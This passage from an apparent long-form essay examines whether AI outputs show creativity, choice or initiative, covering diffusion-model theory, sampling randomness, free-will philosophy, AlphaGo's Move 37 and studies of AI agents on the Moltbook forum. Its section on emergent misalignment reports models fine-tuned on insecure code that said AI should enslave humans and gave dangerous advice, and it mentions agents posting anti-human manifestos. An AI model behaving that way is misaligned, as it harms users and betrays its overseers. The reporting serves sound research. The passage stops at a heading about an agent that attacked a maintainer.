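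Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* attributes it to the training images rather than the network's design. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is enough alone. They trained slightly different networks on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard design produced realistic new faces. When they changed it so that each correction depended on a wider area, it mostly copied the photographs, and when they narrowed the area, the faces came out distorted. The design must therefore matter, but it yields good new images only when it suits the data.

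Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, extended the local theory to networks with attention. The extended theory predicted the networks' outputs early in training with a median *r*² of about 0.85 to 0.93, though the match slowly declined as training continued. They also trained separate networks on two sets of images that had none in common. Given the same starting noise, the networks produced nearly identical new pictures. Patterns common to both sets, together with the noise, were enough to produce these pictures, though someone who saw only one of them might credit the network with an original idea.

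None of this automatically applies to language models, which do not rely on locality and equivariance. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), the physicist Giulio Biroli called the theory "a very important part of the story" but not the whole of it. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar formula for diffusion models that work with separate symbols, such as those in text, but tests it on images.

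### Generalisation that nobody planned

Developers train a model on chosen examples so that it will respond sensibly to other prompts, but they cannot directly choose how it generalises from those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and gave no warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were what the researchers called misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

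Nothing in the coding examples called for enslaving anyone, but a control experiment suggests that the output still came from the training data rather than from a hostile aim the model had formed on its own. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, training on the same code did not have this broad effect. What the examples implied about the assistant therefore seems to have mattered more than the code. One plausible explanation is that training made the model more likely to write as a malicious character would, since text by such characters contains both sabotage and threats.

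Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters, that could strengthen or weaken the behaviour, and that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

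In a harmless case of the same kind, mentions of goblins spread through ChatGPT's answers after OpenAI rewarded a playful style. In both cases, the developers caused a change they did not want or foresee.

Among the sources of unexpected output, unplanned generalisation best supports the claim that an output "came from the system itself". The tendency is stored in the model's parameters, appears across many different prompts, and produces answers that no single training example contains. But the tendency came from training, so it is not something the model initiated. The model's answers alone also do not show whether it has hostile intentions, because that depends on what happens inside it.

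### Sampling noise

The random draw of each token is the most obvious source of variety in a language model's text, and people often describe temperature, which controls how random that draw is, as a creativity setting. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this description in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) by having Llama 2 write stories from the same prompt at different temperatures. Higher temperatures were weakly associated with novelty and more strongly with incoherence, but temperature had no relationship with narrative cohesion or typicality. The study covers only one model and one prompt, but the weak link with novelty suggests that temperature is not the main source of new ideas.

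A model can also produce unusual combinations of words without random sampling. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) used a test of original thinking that asks people to name nouns as different in meaning from each other as possible. GPT-4 scored higher than 96 percent of humans while always choosing the most probable token. Random sampling did not raise its score. It did raise the scores of the other models they tested, but made their results less stable. The test measures only how far apart words are in meaning, which is a narrow part of creativity.

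Random sampling does not guarantee unexpected outputs. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. They had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. They also measured how similar a single model's answers to the same request were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. At temperature 1, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 percent of the requests. Some similarity is inevitable because answers to the same request share a topic, but that does not explain why models from different companies mostly produce the same two metaphors.

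One likely reason is that these companies train their models on overlapping text and reward similar answers. The random draws then change the wording far more often than the idea. A user who asks once and receives a metaphor about a weaver may find it original, while someone who reads all 1,250 answers will find it commonplace. Both can be right, because the exact sentence may be new even though the idea is common.

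### Novelty has causes in people too

A causal explanation of a surprising output removes one common reason for inferring a mind, which is that nothing else could have produced the output. It does not by itself rule out initiative or intention, because human ideas also have causes. Turing pointed out that people cannot be sure their original work did not grow from what they were taught. Benjamin Hoover, a machine learning researcher who studies diffusion models, told Quanta Magazine that human and AI creativity "may not be so different", since people also assemble things from what they have experienced, dreamed or desired.

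Hoover's list includes desire, which makes the comparison difficult. Suppose a cook invents a dish because she wants to use up leftover rice. A neuroscientist might trace every step that led to the dish, but a complete account would still include the brain state that represented using up the rice and guided what she did. Her intention is one of the causes, so finding the causes does not show that she had no intention.

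Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts the pictures made by small convolutional image generators almost exactly, using only training patches, a patch size and some noise. None of these represents what the finished picture should show, so very little is left for an intention to explain in these generators. No comparable account exists of how OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture. The model may have combined ideas from its training data, but a human mathematician would do that too, and it would not show whether any state inside the model represented the aim of settling the problem and guided the search for a proof.

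## Whether a random draw can be a choice

Philosophers debating free will argued about chance and choice long before computers could write. Libertarians in this debate (unrelated to the political movement) hold that people cannot act freely if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything they do, so free actions must be undetermined at least some of the time. The luck objection is that an undetermined action looks like an accident. If nothing about a woman up to the moment of decision settles whether she will lie or tell the truth, then whichever she does seems to be a matter of luck, which is a poor basis for praise or blame.

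*Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* explains that the objection is a special problem for libertarians. They believe that determinism would deprive people of a crucial sort of control, so they have to show how indeterminism supports that control, which has proved difficult. Compatibilists don't have to show this, because they think free will can exist in a deterministic world.

"Random" can mean "not causally determined", but in everyday use it also suggests pointlessness. People who make a crude version of the objection argue that every event is either determined or random, and that nobody is responsible for random events. They assume without argument that an undetermined action, which is random in the first sense, must also be pointless. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), credits David Wiggins with spotting this flaw.

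### The rollback argument

Peter van Inwagen published a more careful version in 2000. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and her choice is undetermined. Suppose God resets the universe to exactly its state shortly before she chose, lets it run forward again, and does this 1,000 times. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the passage, in which Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after 100 replays, counting the original occasion. After 1,000 replays, the totals are 493 and 508. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching the proportions settle would become convinced that the next replay was a matter of chance. He concludes that the original choice was also a matter of chance, because the original occasion was no different from the replays.

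Some libertarians answer that Alice herself causes her action, rather than any event inside her. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, describes the second stage of van Inwagen's argument, in which he adds this agent causation to the story and argues that the outcome still looks like chance. Van Inwagen concluded that free will remains a mystery, not that nobody has it.

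Pruss (2022) argues that stable proportions do not show that Alice's choice is a matter of chance. He compares the patterns that the replays might produce and concludes that settling into fixed proportions is either no evidence about whether Alice has control or slight evidence that she does. The proportions could, for instance, depend on how strong her reasons are on each side. If she had lied only five times in 1,001, her friends would rightly call her honest, but her honesty would not explain why she lied those five times and not five others. So the proportion may reflect her character even if each outcome is luck.

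### Replaying a language model

Language models allow a close analogue of van Inwagen's experiment. In 1,000 replays of the earlier "She opened the" example at temperature 1, "door" should appear about 867 times, "letter" about 117 times and "volcano" about 16 times. A word with probability *p* should appear *np* times on average in *n* replays, with a standard deviation (the typical scatter around that average) equal to the square root of *np*(1 − *p*). For "volcano" the standard deviation is about 4, so most batches of 1,000 replays will contain the word between 8 and 24 times.

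However, God's replay restores the entire universe, so the equivalent on a computer would also restore the random number generator's seed. With the same seed, a model that wrote "volcano" once would write it in all 1,000 replays. The words vary only if someone changes the seed between replays. A model that draws its words this way is deterministic, so the luck objection does not strictly apply to it.

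The problem the objection identifies remains. The parameters and the prompt give "volcano" a 1-in-63 chance of appearing. Whether a particular replay contains the word depends on a number from the generator, which has no connection with doors, letters or volcanoes. As with Alice, the proportions describe the model, but the individual outcome depends on something that is not a reason for it.

Replays would be more informative about an agent's actions than about single words. Suppose someone ran the program behind the email to Shevlin 1,000 times from the same starting point with different seeds. The exact email would almost certainly never recur, but the agent might write to some researcher in 900 of the runs, or in only three. We can't tell which from a single surprising email. If it were 900, the tendency to write would come from the model and its instructions, and the random draws would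 have affected little except the wording. If it were three, the email would be due in large part to luck.

### Removing the draw, or choosing it

Setting the temperature to 0 tests whether an output depended on a random draw. At that setting, the model in the example writes "door" every time. If an unexpected output still appears at temperature 0, sampling was not needed to produce it. GPT-4's lists of unrelated nouns, described in the previous section, still appear at temperature 0.

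Passing this test does not make an output a choice, since a pocket calculator also works without random draws. Temperature 0 also does not remove every accident, because the rounding differences described earlier can remain. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences early in a model's reasoning can change the rest of it and affect whether the answer is correct. A model might therefore reach a different conclusion because more people happened to be using the server.

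Another test is to ask who chose the seed. If a user sets it to her birthday and the model writes "volcano", she has determined the word without choosing it, because she didn't know which word her birthday would produce. If she tries one seed after another until "volcano" appears, which takes 63 attempts on average, she has chosen it. The generator works the same way in both cases, but the second is a choice because she looked at the results and kept the one she wanted.

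If a program took the seed from the clock, nobody chose the word in either sense. The model did not choose the seed, and after it computes the probabilities, it has no influence on which token the sampling procedure picks. So under almost any theory of choice, a single draw is not the model's choice. This leaves open whether a larger process that contains random draws can be a choice.

### Keshet's argument

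Keshet argues that a random draw cannot be a choice, at least in the systems people now use. His argument depends on two kinds of aboutness, or intentionality. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that displays 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret the display, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken.

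The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency. People blame someone for a deliberate deception, which expresses a commitment she can answer for, but not for harm she causes during an epileptic seizure.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, meaning that an agent can regard what it does as its own. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she is committed to, and can recognise later whether she kept it.
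3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility. It consists of acting for reasons and owning one's actions, and does not require indeterminism.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

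The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Keshet supports this step by describing how models use patterns learned from text to turn sequences of tokens into probabilities. He draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. He thinks models that also process images or sound have the same problem, because text still tends to dominate what they produce. He finds no sign that a model endorses or disowns its outputs, and he argues that sampling doesn't make it their author, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

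That last claim is well supported and does not depend on the rest of the argument. Someone who believes that language models have intentions can still accept that a random draw is not one of them. The full argument concerns moral responsibility, so it could succeed without showing that models never choose. A dog that picks one of two bowls makes a choice in the ordinary sense, but few people would hold it morally responsible.

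### What reinforcement learning changes

Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward sampled answers. A random draw can therefore have a lasting effect on what the model tends to do, which matters for the fourth step.

The simplest version of the method shows how. After a draw, the training program changes the score of each token *i* by

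$$\Delta z_i = \eta R\,(d_i - p_i)$$

where *R* is the reward, *η* sets the size of the adjustment, *d*ᵢ is 1 for the token drawn and 0 for the others, and *p*ᵢ is the token's probability. Suppose the model happens to draw "volcano", the scoring procedure gives it a reward of 1, and *η* is also 1. The score of "volcano" rises from 0 to 0.98, while "door" falls from 4 to 3.13 and "letter" from 2 to 1.88. The probability of "volcano" is now 0.083, so a word that appeared once in 63 draws appears once in 12. Real training adjusts the parameters that produce the scores, and by much smaller amounts, but the principle is the same.

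Keshet writes that the training objective captures statistical regularities in language, not truth. This is no longer accurate for a model whose developers reward it only when its code passes tests or its proof is correct. Its later outputs depend partly on which of its earlier outputs succeeded. Keshet could reply that any meaning in the result still comes from the people who designed the tests. That may be right, but it differs from the argument that sampling plays no part in training.

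### Three objections that Keshet considers

Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does. Keshet replies that treating a system this way is a useful tool for the observer but does not make the beliefs meaningful to the system itself. This reply assumes that there is some further fact about meaning beyond what a system does and how it is organised, which Dennett disputed.

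Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so anything with the right organisation has the state, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good answer to someone who judges by behaviour alone, but functionalists also care about the causal steps between input and output. If one system looked up its answers in an enormous table and another worked out the same answers, a functionalist could say that only the second reasons.

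Compatibilists require that actions respond to reasons. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) holds that language models show a compatibilist form of free will in the way they adjust to reasons. Keshet accepts the requirement but argues that models do not meet it, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. Keshet also points out that a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. This is a fair criticism of models that do so, although people are inconsistent as well. But the statistics alone do not show that models fail to respond to reasons, since electrical and chemical processes govern a person's brain and she can still respond to reasons.

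### Chance before a decision

In his 1978 essay, Dennett tried to find a role for chance in human decisions that would not turn them into accidents. He began with a harmless case, in which a shopper wants a can of tomato soup and faces hundreds of identical cans, all about equally close. If a random process in her nervous system determines which can she reaches for, her action still makes sense, because she wanted soup and didn't care which can she got. But this gives libertarians very little. As Dennett put it, being free to pick a can is no use to someone who isn't free to choose between buying and stealing it.

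Dennett also thought that if chance is to matter in a decision, it has to come before deliberation ends. He wrote that it would be "insane" to hope that something would flip a coin once a person had worked out the best course of action. He proposed that when someone faces an important decision, a process in her produces a series of considerations, partly by chance. She rejects some as irrelevant and weighs the rest, which explain her decision.

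His example is Jones, a graduate student who must choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. She thinks of six considerations, such as the salaries and the quality of the students, and based on these she accepts the job at Swarthmore. Afterwards she thinks of a seventh that would have made her choose Chicago. If chance determined which considerations she thought of in time, nobody could have predicted her decision, even with complete knowledge of her preferences. Yet either decision would have been hers, and she could have given good reasons for it.

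Dennett's model also allows upbringing to influence decisions without dictating every one, since a moral education can make some considerations more likely to come to mind. Training similarly changes which continuations a language model is likely to produce.

Near the end of the essay, Dennett admitted that his model does not need indeterminism. The considerations only have to arise without a pattern, and an ordinary pseudo-random number generator is enough for that. Libertarians may therefore feel that he has not given them what they wanted. But if a deterministic generator would serve as well as true chance in Jones's head, the fact that a computer's random numbers follow from a seed is no reason to deny that the computer can choose.

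Sampling can play any of the roles that Dennett described. When a model draws between two synonyms, the draw resembles the shopper's hand reaching for a can. When a model has to answer "yes" or "no" and then stop, the draw comes after all the computation, like the coin flip that Dennett called insane. When a draw introduces an idea early in a long piece of reasoning, the model uses that idea in all its later computation and may eventually reject it. The drawing procedure is the same in each case, so a token's randomness does not show which role it played.

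### Noise in the timing of human movement

Human actions may involve something like the shopper's random process. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, people made a simple movement whenever they liked. Electrical activity over the brain began to build up a second or more before the movement, well before people reported an urge to move. Many researchers took this build-up, called the readiness potential, as a sign that the brain had already decided.

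Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed another explanation. In their model, a movement begins when a fluctuating level of activity *x* crosses a threshold. At each small step in time Δ*t*, the level changes by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

The constant *I* is a steady push towards movement, *k* makes activity leak away, and *ξ* is random noise, scaled by *c*. Because participants have been told to move at some point, activity rises close to the threshold, and noise then largely determines when it crosses. The build-up appears because researchers align their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Every recording they use ends with a crossing, so the average slopes upwards even though no process was steadily preparing the movement.

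Sixteen people took part in the experiments. The researchers fitted the model to how long participants waited before pressing a button, and the same settings then reproduced the early part of the average build-up with an *r*² of 0.96. In a second experiment, participants had to press immediately when they heard a click, which came at unpredictable times. Their fastest responses tended to follow brain activity that had begun to shift before the click. Participants could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, so this suggests that activity is sometimes near the threshold by chance.

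Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity, not that it does. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues later found that brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before self-initiated actions. The model could reproduce this only if it also assumed that the noise decreases before the action, which points to some kind of preparation.

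Even on the original account, noise does not determine what people do. In an example from Schurger and colleagues, someone reading the newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach will probably take a sip eventually because she wants coffee, and noise may explain why she reaches for it now and not half a second later. They suggest that noise might also tip the balance between a coffee and a muffin if she is both thirsty and hungry, though they did not test this. Participants in the experiment had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so the results are weak evidence about decisions like Jones's. But the results do suggest that an action can be partly random and still belong to the person who performs it.

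### Free will as a matter of explanation

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List thinks that unpredictability and indeterminism are the wrong things to look for in deciding whether something has free will. For example, he prefers non-alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. List says that something has free will if it is an intentional agent that acts on beliefs and desires, if it has alternative courses of action, and if its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. In his view, an AI system meets these conditions if the best explanation of its behaviour describes it that way.

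List holds that even a deterministic machine can have alternatives at some levels of description. The complete state of a computer, including the seed, permits only one next step. A description of what the computer represents and aims at omits most of those details, so it is compatible with several next steps. He compares this to explaining a person's vote by her preferences rather than by the state of each neuron.

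*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies similar conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined two such agents, the Minecraft-playing Voyager and a fictional military drone, and found that both met all three conditions. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he argued that nobody can observe free will from the inside, so the test has to be whether an outside observer must assume that something chooses freely in order to understand what it does.

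The word "must" matters because people readily describe alarm clocks and malfunctioning computers as if they had minds, so an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires can feel natural when it isn't needed. List says that a purely mechanical description explains a chess program just as well as one in terms of choice, even though the program considers possible moves and takes the one with the highest value. He would attribute free will only where the mechanical description is worse or practically impossible. Whether a machine has free will then depends partly on how well people understand it, and better tools for explaining a network could in principle remove a freedom that it seemed to have.

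List's condition of control is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of his account. He says that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would do so again with the same state in similar circumstances. "Volcano" fails the second requirement because, with the same scores and a different seed, the model would write something else 62 times out of 63. Alice's decision to tell the truth also fails if her state of mind leads to a lie in half of the replays. So a system could have free will by List's definition without controlling every word it samples.

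### Move 37

The AlphaGo move that upset experts' assumptions was move 37 in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google said that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it, and gave the same figure for Lee's celebrated move 78 in the fourth game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying he had thought the program was "based on probability calculation" and "merely a machine", but that this move changed his mind.

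The figure is an estimate of how likely a human expert was to play the move, not of how likely AlphaGo was to play it. About 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, so a program that placed its stones at random would have played Move 37 about once in 325 attempts, roughly 30 times as often as the estimate for a human expert. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that anyone can play an original move by playing randomly, but a creative move must also be effective.

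AlphaGo found an effective one by combining two neural networks with a search. The policy network, which first learned from thousands of expert games, estimated how likely each move was. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. Both also benefited from games in which versions of the program played each other. Silver (2016) explains that Go programs use such policies to narrow the search to promising moves and to sample moves in simulated games. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of, in simplified form,

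$$Q + \frac{cP}{1+N}$$

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found for the move so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that look likely but have not been tried much. For a move with a *P* of 0.5, this term falls to *c* times 0.0001 after 4,999 tries, the same as for an untried move with a *P* of 1 in 10,000. The search therefore rarely tries an improbable move at first, but if the positions that follow it turn out well, its *Q* rises and the search tries it more often. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

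The program played Move 37 despite its low probability because the search found that it improved the chances of winning. Both the simulated games and the training involved random draws. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey lists several sources of randomness in training and concludes that a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, would not necessarily have played the same move. But the randomness came before the final selection, as it does in Dennett's model.

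Unlike "volcano", Move 37 also roughly passes List's test of control. AlphaGo would not have played the move if the search had rated it badly, and with similar ratings it would probably have played it again. Whether AlphaGo chose the move in a richer sense depends on whether it differs enough from List's chess program. Both select moves by how good they are for winning, an aim people gave them. They differ in that nobody can describe AlphaGo's evaluation of a position in a few simple rules.

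### Where selection happens in current models

AlphaGo kept its candidate moves separate from the process that selected among them. In language models, selection can happen at several points, sometimes outside the model.

| Process | What varies by chance | What selects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the last word of an answer | The word | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning | Whole answers | A scoring procedure, which changes the model |
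| Majority vote | Several answers to one question | Agreement among the answers |
| Search with a scorer | Several answers or partial answers | A test or a second model |
| Asking again | Several replies | The user |
| Long reasoning | Ideas introduced along the way | The model's own later computation |

Voting and scoring have very different effects on unusual answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. A majority vote among five attempts is correct 68 percent of the time, so voting reduces the influence of luck. It also filters out rare answers, good or bad. An answer with a probability of 1 in 63 will almost never win a vote, but it has an 80 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. If a scorer can reliably recognise that answer as the best, search can turn up something like Move 37.

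Keshet denies that selecting the most frequent answer, or the one that an external procedure scores highest, amounts to deliberation, since neither requires understanding any of the answers. This is convincing for a majority vote, because a short program can count answers. It is also convincing when the user picks the best of several replies, because the user is then making the selection. The case of an external test is less clear. The test may check exactly what makes an answer good, but the model need not take part in it.

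Long reasoning is the hardest case for Keshet, because the model both produces ideas and keeps or drops them. He replies that the later steps are still token sequences that follow learned patterns. That explains how the selection happens, but not whether it responds to reasons. Researchers could test this by editing the reasoning partway through. If a model has written that a proposed proof fails for the number 2, they could change the text to say that it works for 2 and let the model continue, using many seeds and wordings. If the model usually abandons the proof in the original version and keeps it in the edited one, the difference comes from the stated reason rather than the random draws. If it abandons the proof equally often in both, the stated reason was not why it did so.

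## What initiative is, tested on AI agents that seemed to show it

A translator may have good reasons for every word she picks, even though her client decided that there should be a translation. Similarly, an AI system could respond to reasons at every step without having started anything. Whether it took the initiative is a separate question that depends on what "initiative" means.

### Arendt on beginning something new

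In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished three human activities. Labour, such as cooking and cleaning, meets the body's needs and never ends. Work makes lasting objects, such as tables, according to a plan. Action is what people do among one another through words and deeds, and in its most general sense it means taking an initiative. Arendt thought people can take initiative because each of them was once a beginning, a newcomer to the world by birth.

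She contrasted action with what statistics would lead us to expect. Statistics describes large numbers and long periods, and a deed appears there only as a deviation. She wrote that something new happens "against the overwhelming odds of statistical laws and their probability".

Arendt was writing about what observers can expect from past events, not about the mechanism that produces the next one. Her account therefore does not imply that a language model can never begin anything because it computes probabilities, and human conduct has statistics too. Nor does it imply that any sufficiently improbable output is a beginning, a standard that nearly every 200-token email would meet, however dull. Arendt called the origin of life an infinite improbability, yet nobody took the initiative there. She held that a deed reveals who someone is, so improbability without a person behind it is not action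 in her sense.

An act can show initiative without being improbable. A neighbour who clears the snow from everyone's steps each winter takes the initiative every time, although the whole street expects it. Arendt's useful idea is that someone who takes the initiative begins a course of action rather than merely carrying on one that others began.

### Software that takes the next step

Computer scientists use "initiative" in a more modest sense. In mixed-initiative software, either the person or the program can take the next step in a task. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, sets out principles for designing such software. Its main example is LookOut, a program that scanned the email a user was reading and could offer to schedule a meeting.

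LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted help, and then compared the expected value of each option *a*:

$$EU(a) = p\,u(a, \text{wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(a, \text{unwanted})$$

Here *u* is how good or bad the option would be for the user in each case. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0. Opening the calendar is worth 10 if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, and asking her first is worth 6 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. The program should then do nothing if *p* is below 1/7, ask if *p* is between 1/7 and 1/2, and open the calendar if *p* is above 1/2.

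LookOut may surprise a user by opening a calendar they never asked for, but its designers supplied its aim, its options and its rule for choosing among them. Its initiative consists of taking the next step in someone else's task.

The inference from novelty needs a stricter sense. Initiative in this sense means starting a course of action that no instruction, schedule or trigger called for, in pursuit of an aim that nobody handed over. Four questions help to test for it:

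1. What triggered the behaviour?
2. Who set the aim?
3. Who chose the means?
4. Does the aim persist when circumstances change?

Someone can show initiative about means without having chosen the aim. For example, an employee whose manager tells her to cut costs may think of a way that would never have occurred to the manager. Persistence matters because it distinguishes an aim from an accident. If an agent emails a researcher by chance, we would expect no further attempt when the email bounces, whereas an agent that aims to reach her will look for another address.

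### People are prompted too

One objection is that no human would pass this test. People get up because an alarm rings, go to work because a contract requires it and speak because someone spoke to them. Evolution and their parents gave them most of their aims.

Initiative comes in degrees, depending on how much of the particular aim was already in the instructions. Suppose a nurse sent to take one patient's temperature notices that the woman in the next bed is about to receive a drug she is allergic to, and phones the pharmacy. Most people would say the nurse took the initiative, although the hospital had already given her the general aim of keeping patients safe. That aim covers thousands of possible actions, and nobody had told her to question this prescription. If she then founded a charity for people with drug allergies, she would have gone much further beyond her instructions.

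The same standard can apply to a model. Nobody chooses their own temperament, but a generous person's gifts are still her initiative. Likewise, a model did not initiate the tendencies it got from training, but that doesn't rule out initiative in what it does because of them. Arendt similarly wrote that the company of others may stimulate a person's action but does not condition it.

Memory is a more serious difference. The nurse will still care about the allergy tomorrow, whereas an agent's aims carry over between sessions only as notes that a program feeds back to the model. But a person with severe amnesia may also rely on a notebook, and few would say she can never take the initiative.

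The objection therefore shows that a prompt doesn't rule out initiative. But anyone who infers initiative from a surprising output still needs to know what the prompt contained.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum that allowed only AI agents to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents had debated their own consciousness, published manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

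In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents over 14 days to find out how much of this activity came from people. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, which were at least four hours on Moltbook. At each of these "heartbeats", the agent reads the forum, may post, and goes dormant. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time, which should make the timing of its posts less regular.

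Li measured the rhythm with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation *σ* of the times between an agent's posts divided by their mean *μ*:

$$CoV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

An agent that waits 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours between posts has a CoV of 0.16. One that waits 0.2, 9, 1, 0.3 and 9.5 hours has the same average but a CoV of 1.07. Posting at random moments gives a CoV of about 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

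This calculation required at least five posts, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Of these, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and the rest as in between. The other 82 percent of agents had posted too rarely to classify, so these figures do not describe Moltbook as a whole.

Timing can also be irregular when no human has influenced the posts. If an agent posts every four hours but its owner switches the computer off for one weekend, a single gap of 60 hours among 20 regular ones raises its CoV from 0 to 1.8. Li had no posts whose origin was known for certain, and the timing categories were not significantly associated with signs of human influence in the posts' content, so the main check on the method came about by accident.

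On 31 January Moltbook went offline after the security company Wiz found its database open to anyone. According to the database, about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed to have. Moltbook reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

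In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were watching over the irregular agents, since attentive owners would reconnect first. But Li also explains a surge of regular posters after the restart by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before the human operators. This explanation conflicts with the fact that the reset applied to every agent. The shutdown therefore gives the classification some support, but less than Li suggests.

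Li also took six phenomena that had attracted public attention and traced each one to the first agent that posted about it. The last column shows how many times more common each phenomenon was before the shutdown than after it.

| Phenomenon | Timing of the first poster | Ratio, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88 |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48 |
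| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.22 |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.93 |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.55 |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, but that does not show that people started all six. Li takes most of the declines as a sign that the topics depended on human effort. Yet "my human" declined more than Crustafarianism did, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". A topic could evidently fade even if nobody had prompted it by hand. Li adds that the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding post, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, looks like human writing, but language models can easily write that way too.

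If Li's classification is even roughly right, a departure from routine on Moltbook was a sign that a person had stepped in, though observers tend to take such departures as evidence that a machine has started acting for itself.

Posting regularly did not show initiative either. A clock triggered the agents' posts, their owners' files described their personalities, and Moltbook's file suggested topics. "Autonomous" in Li's study means only that the timing of an agent's posts shows no sign of a person prompting it by hand. There is also little evidence of persistence. Of 629 agents initially classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study, and Li suspects that their owners had abandoned them.

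*Agents in the Wild*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It covers 27,269 agents over nine days and reports that they "spontaneously" developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. But it also describes an "illusion of sociality". Only 4.1 percent of interactions were reciprocal, 88.8 percent of comments were shallow, and the agents that discussed consciousness the most interacted the least.

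The two studies are partly compatible, because a person could have started a church that thousands of agents then joined without further prompting. A pattern can also form without anyone intending it, as when people taking the same short cut across a lawn wear a path. So even if Moltbook's religion did arise spontaneously, that would be a fact about the population and wouldn't show that a particular agent began it in pursuit of an aim of its own.

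### The agent that attacked a maintainer

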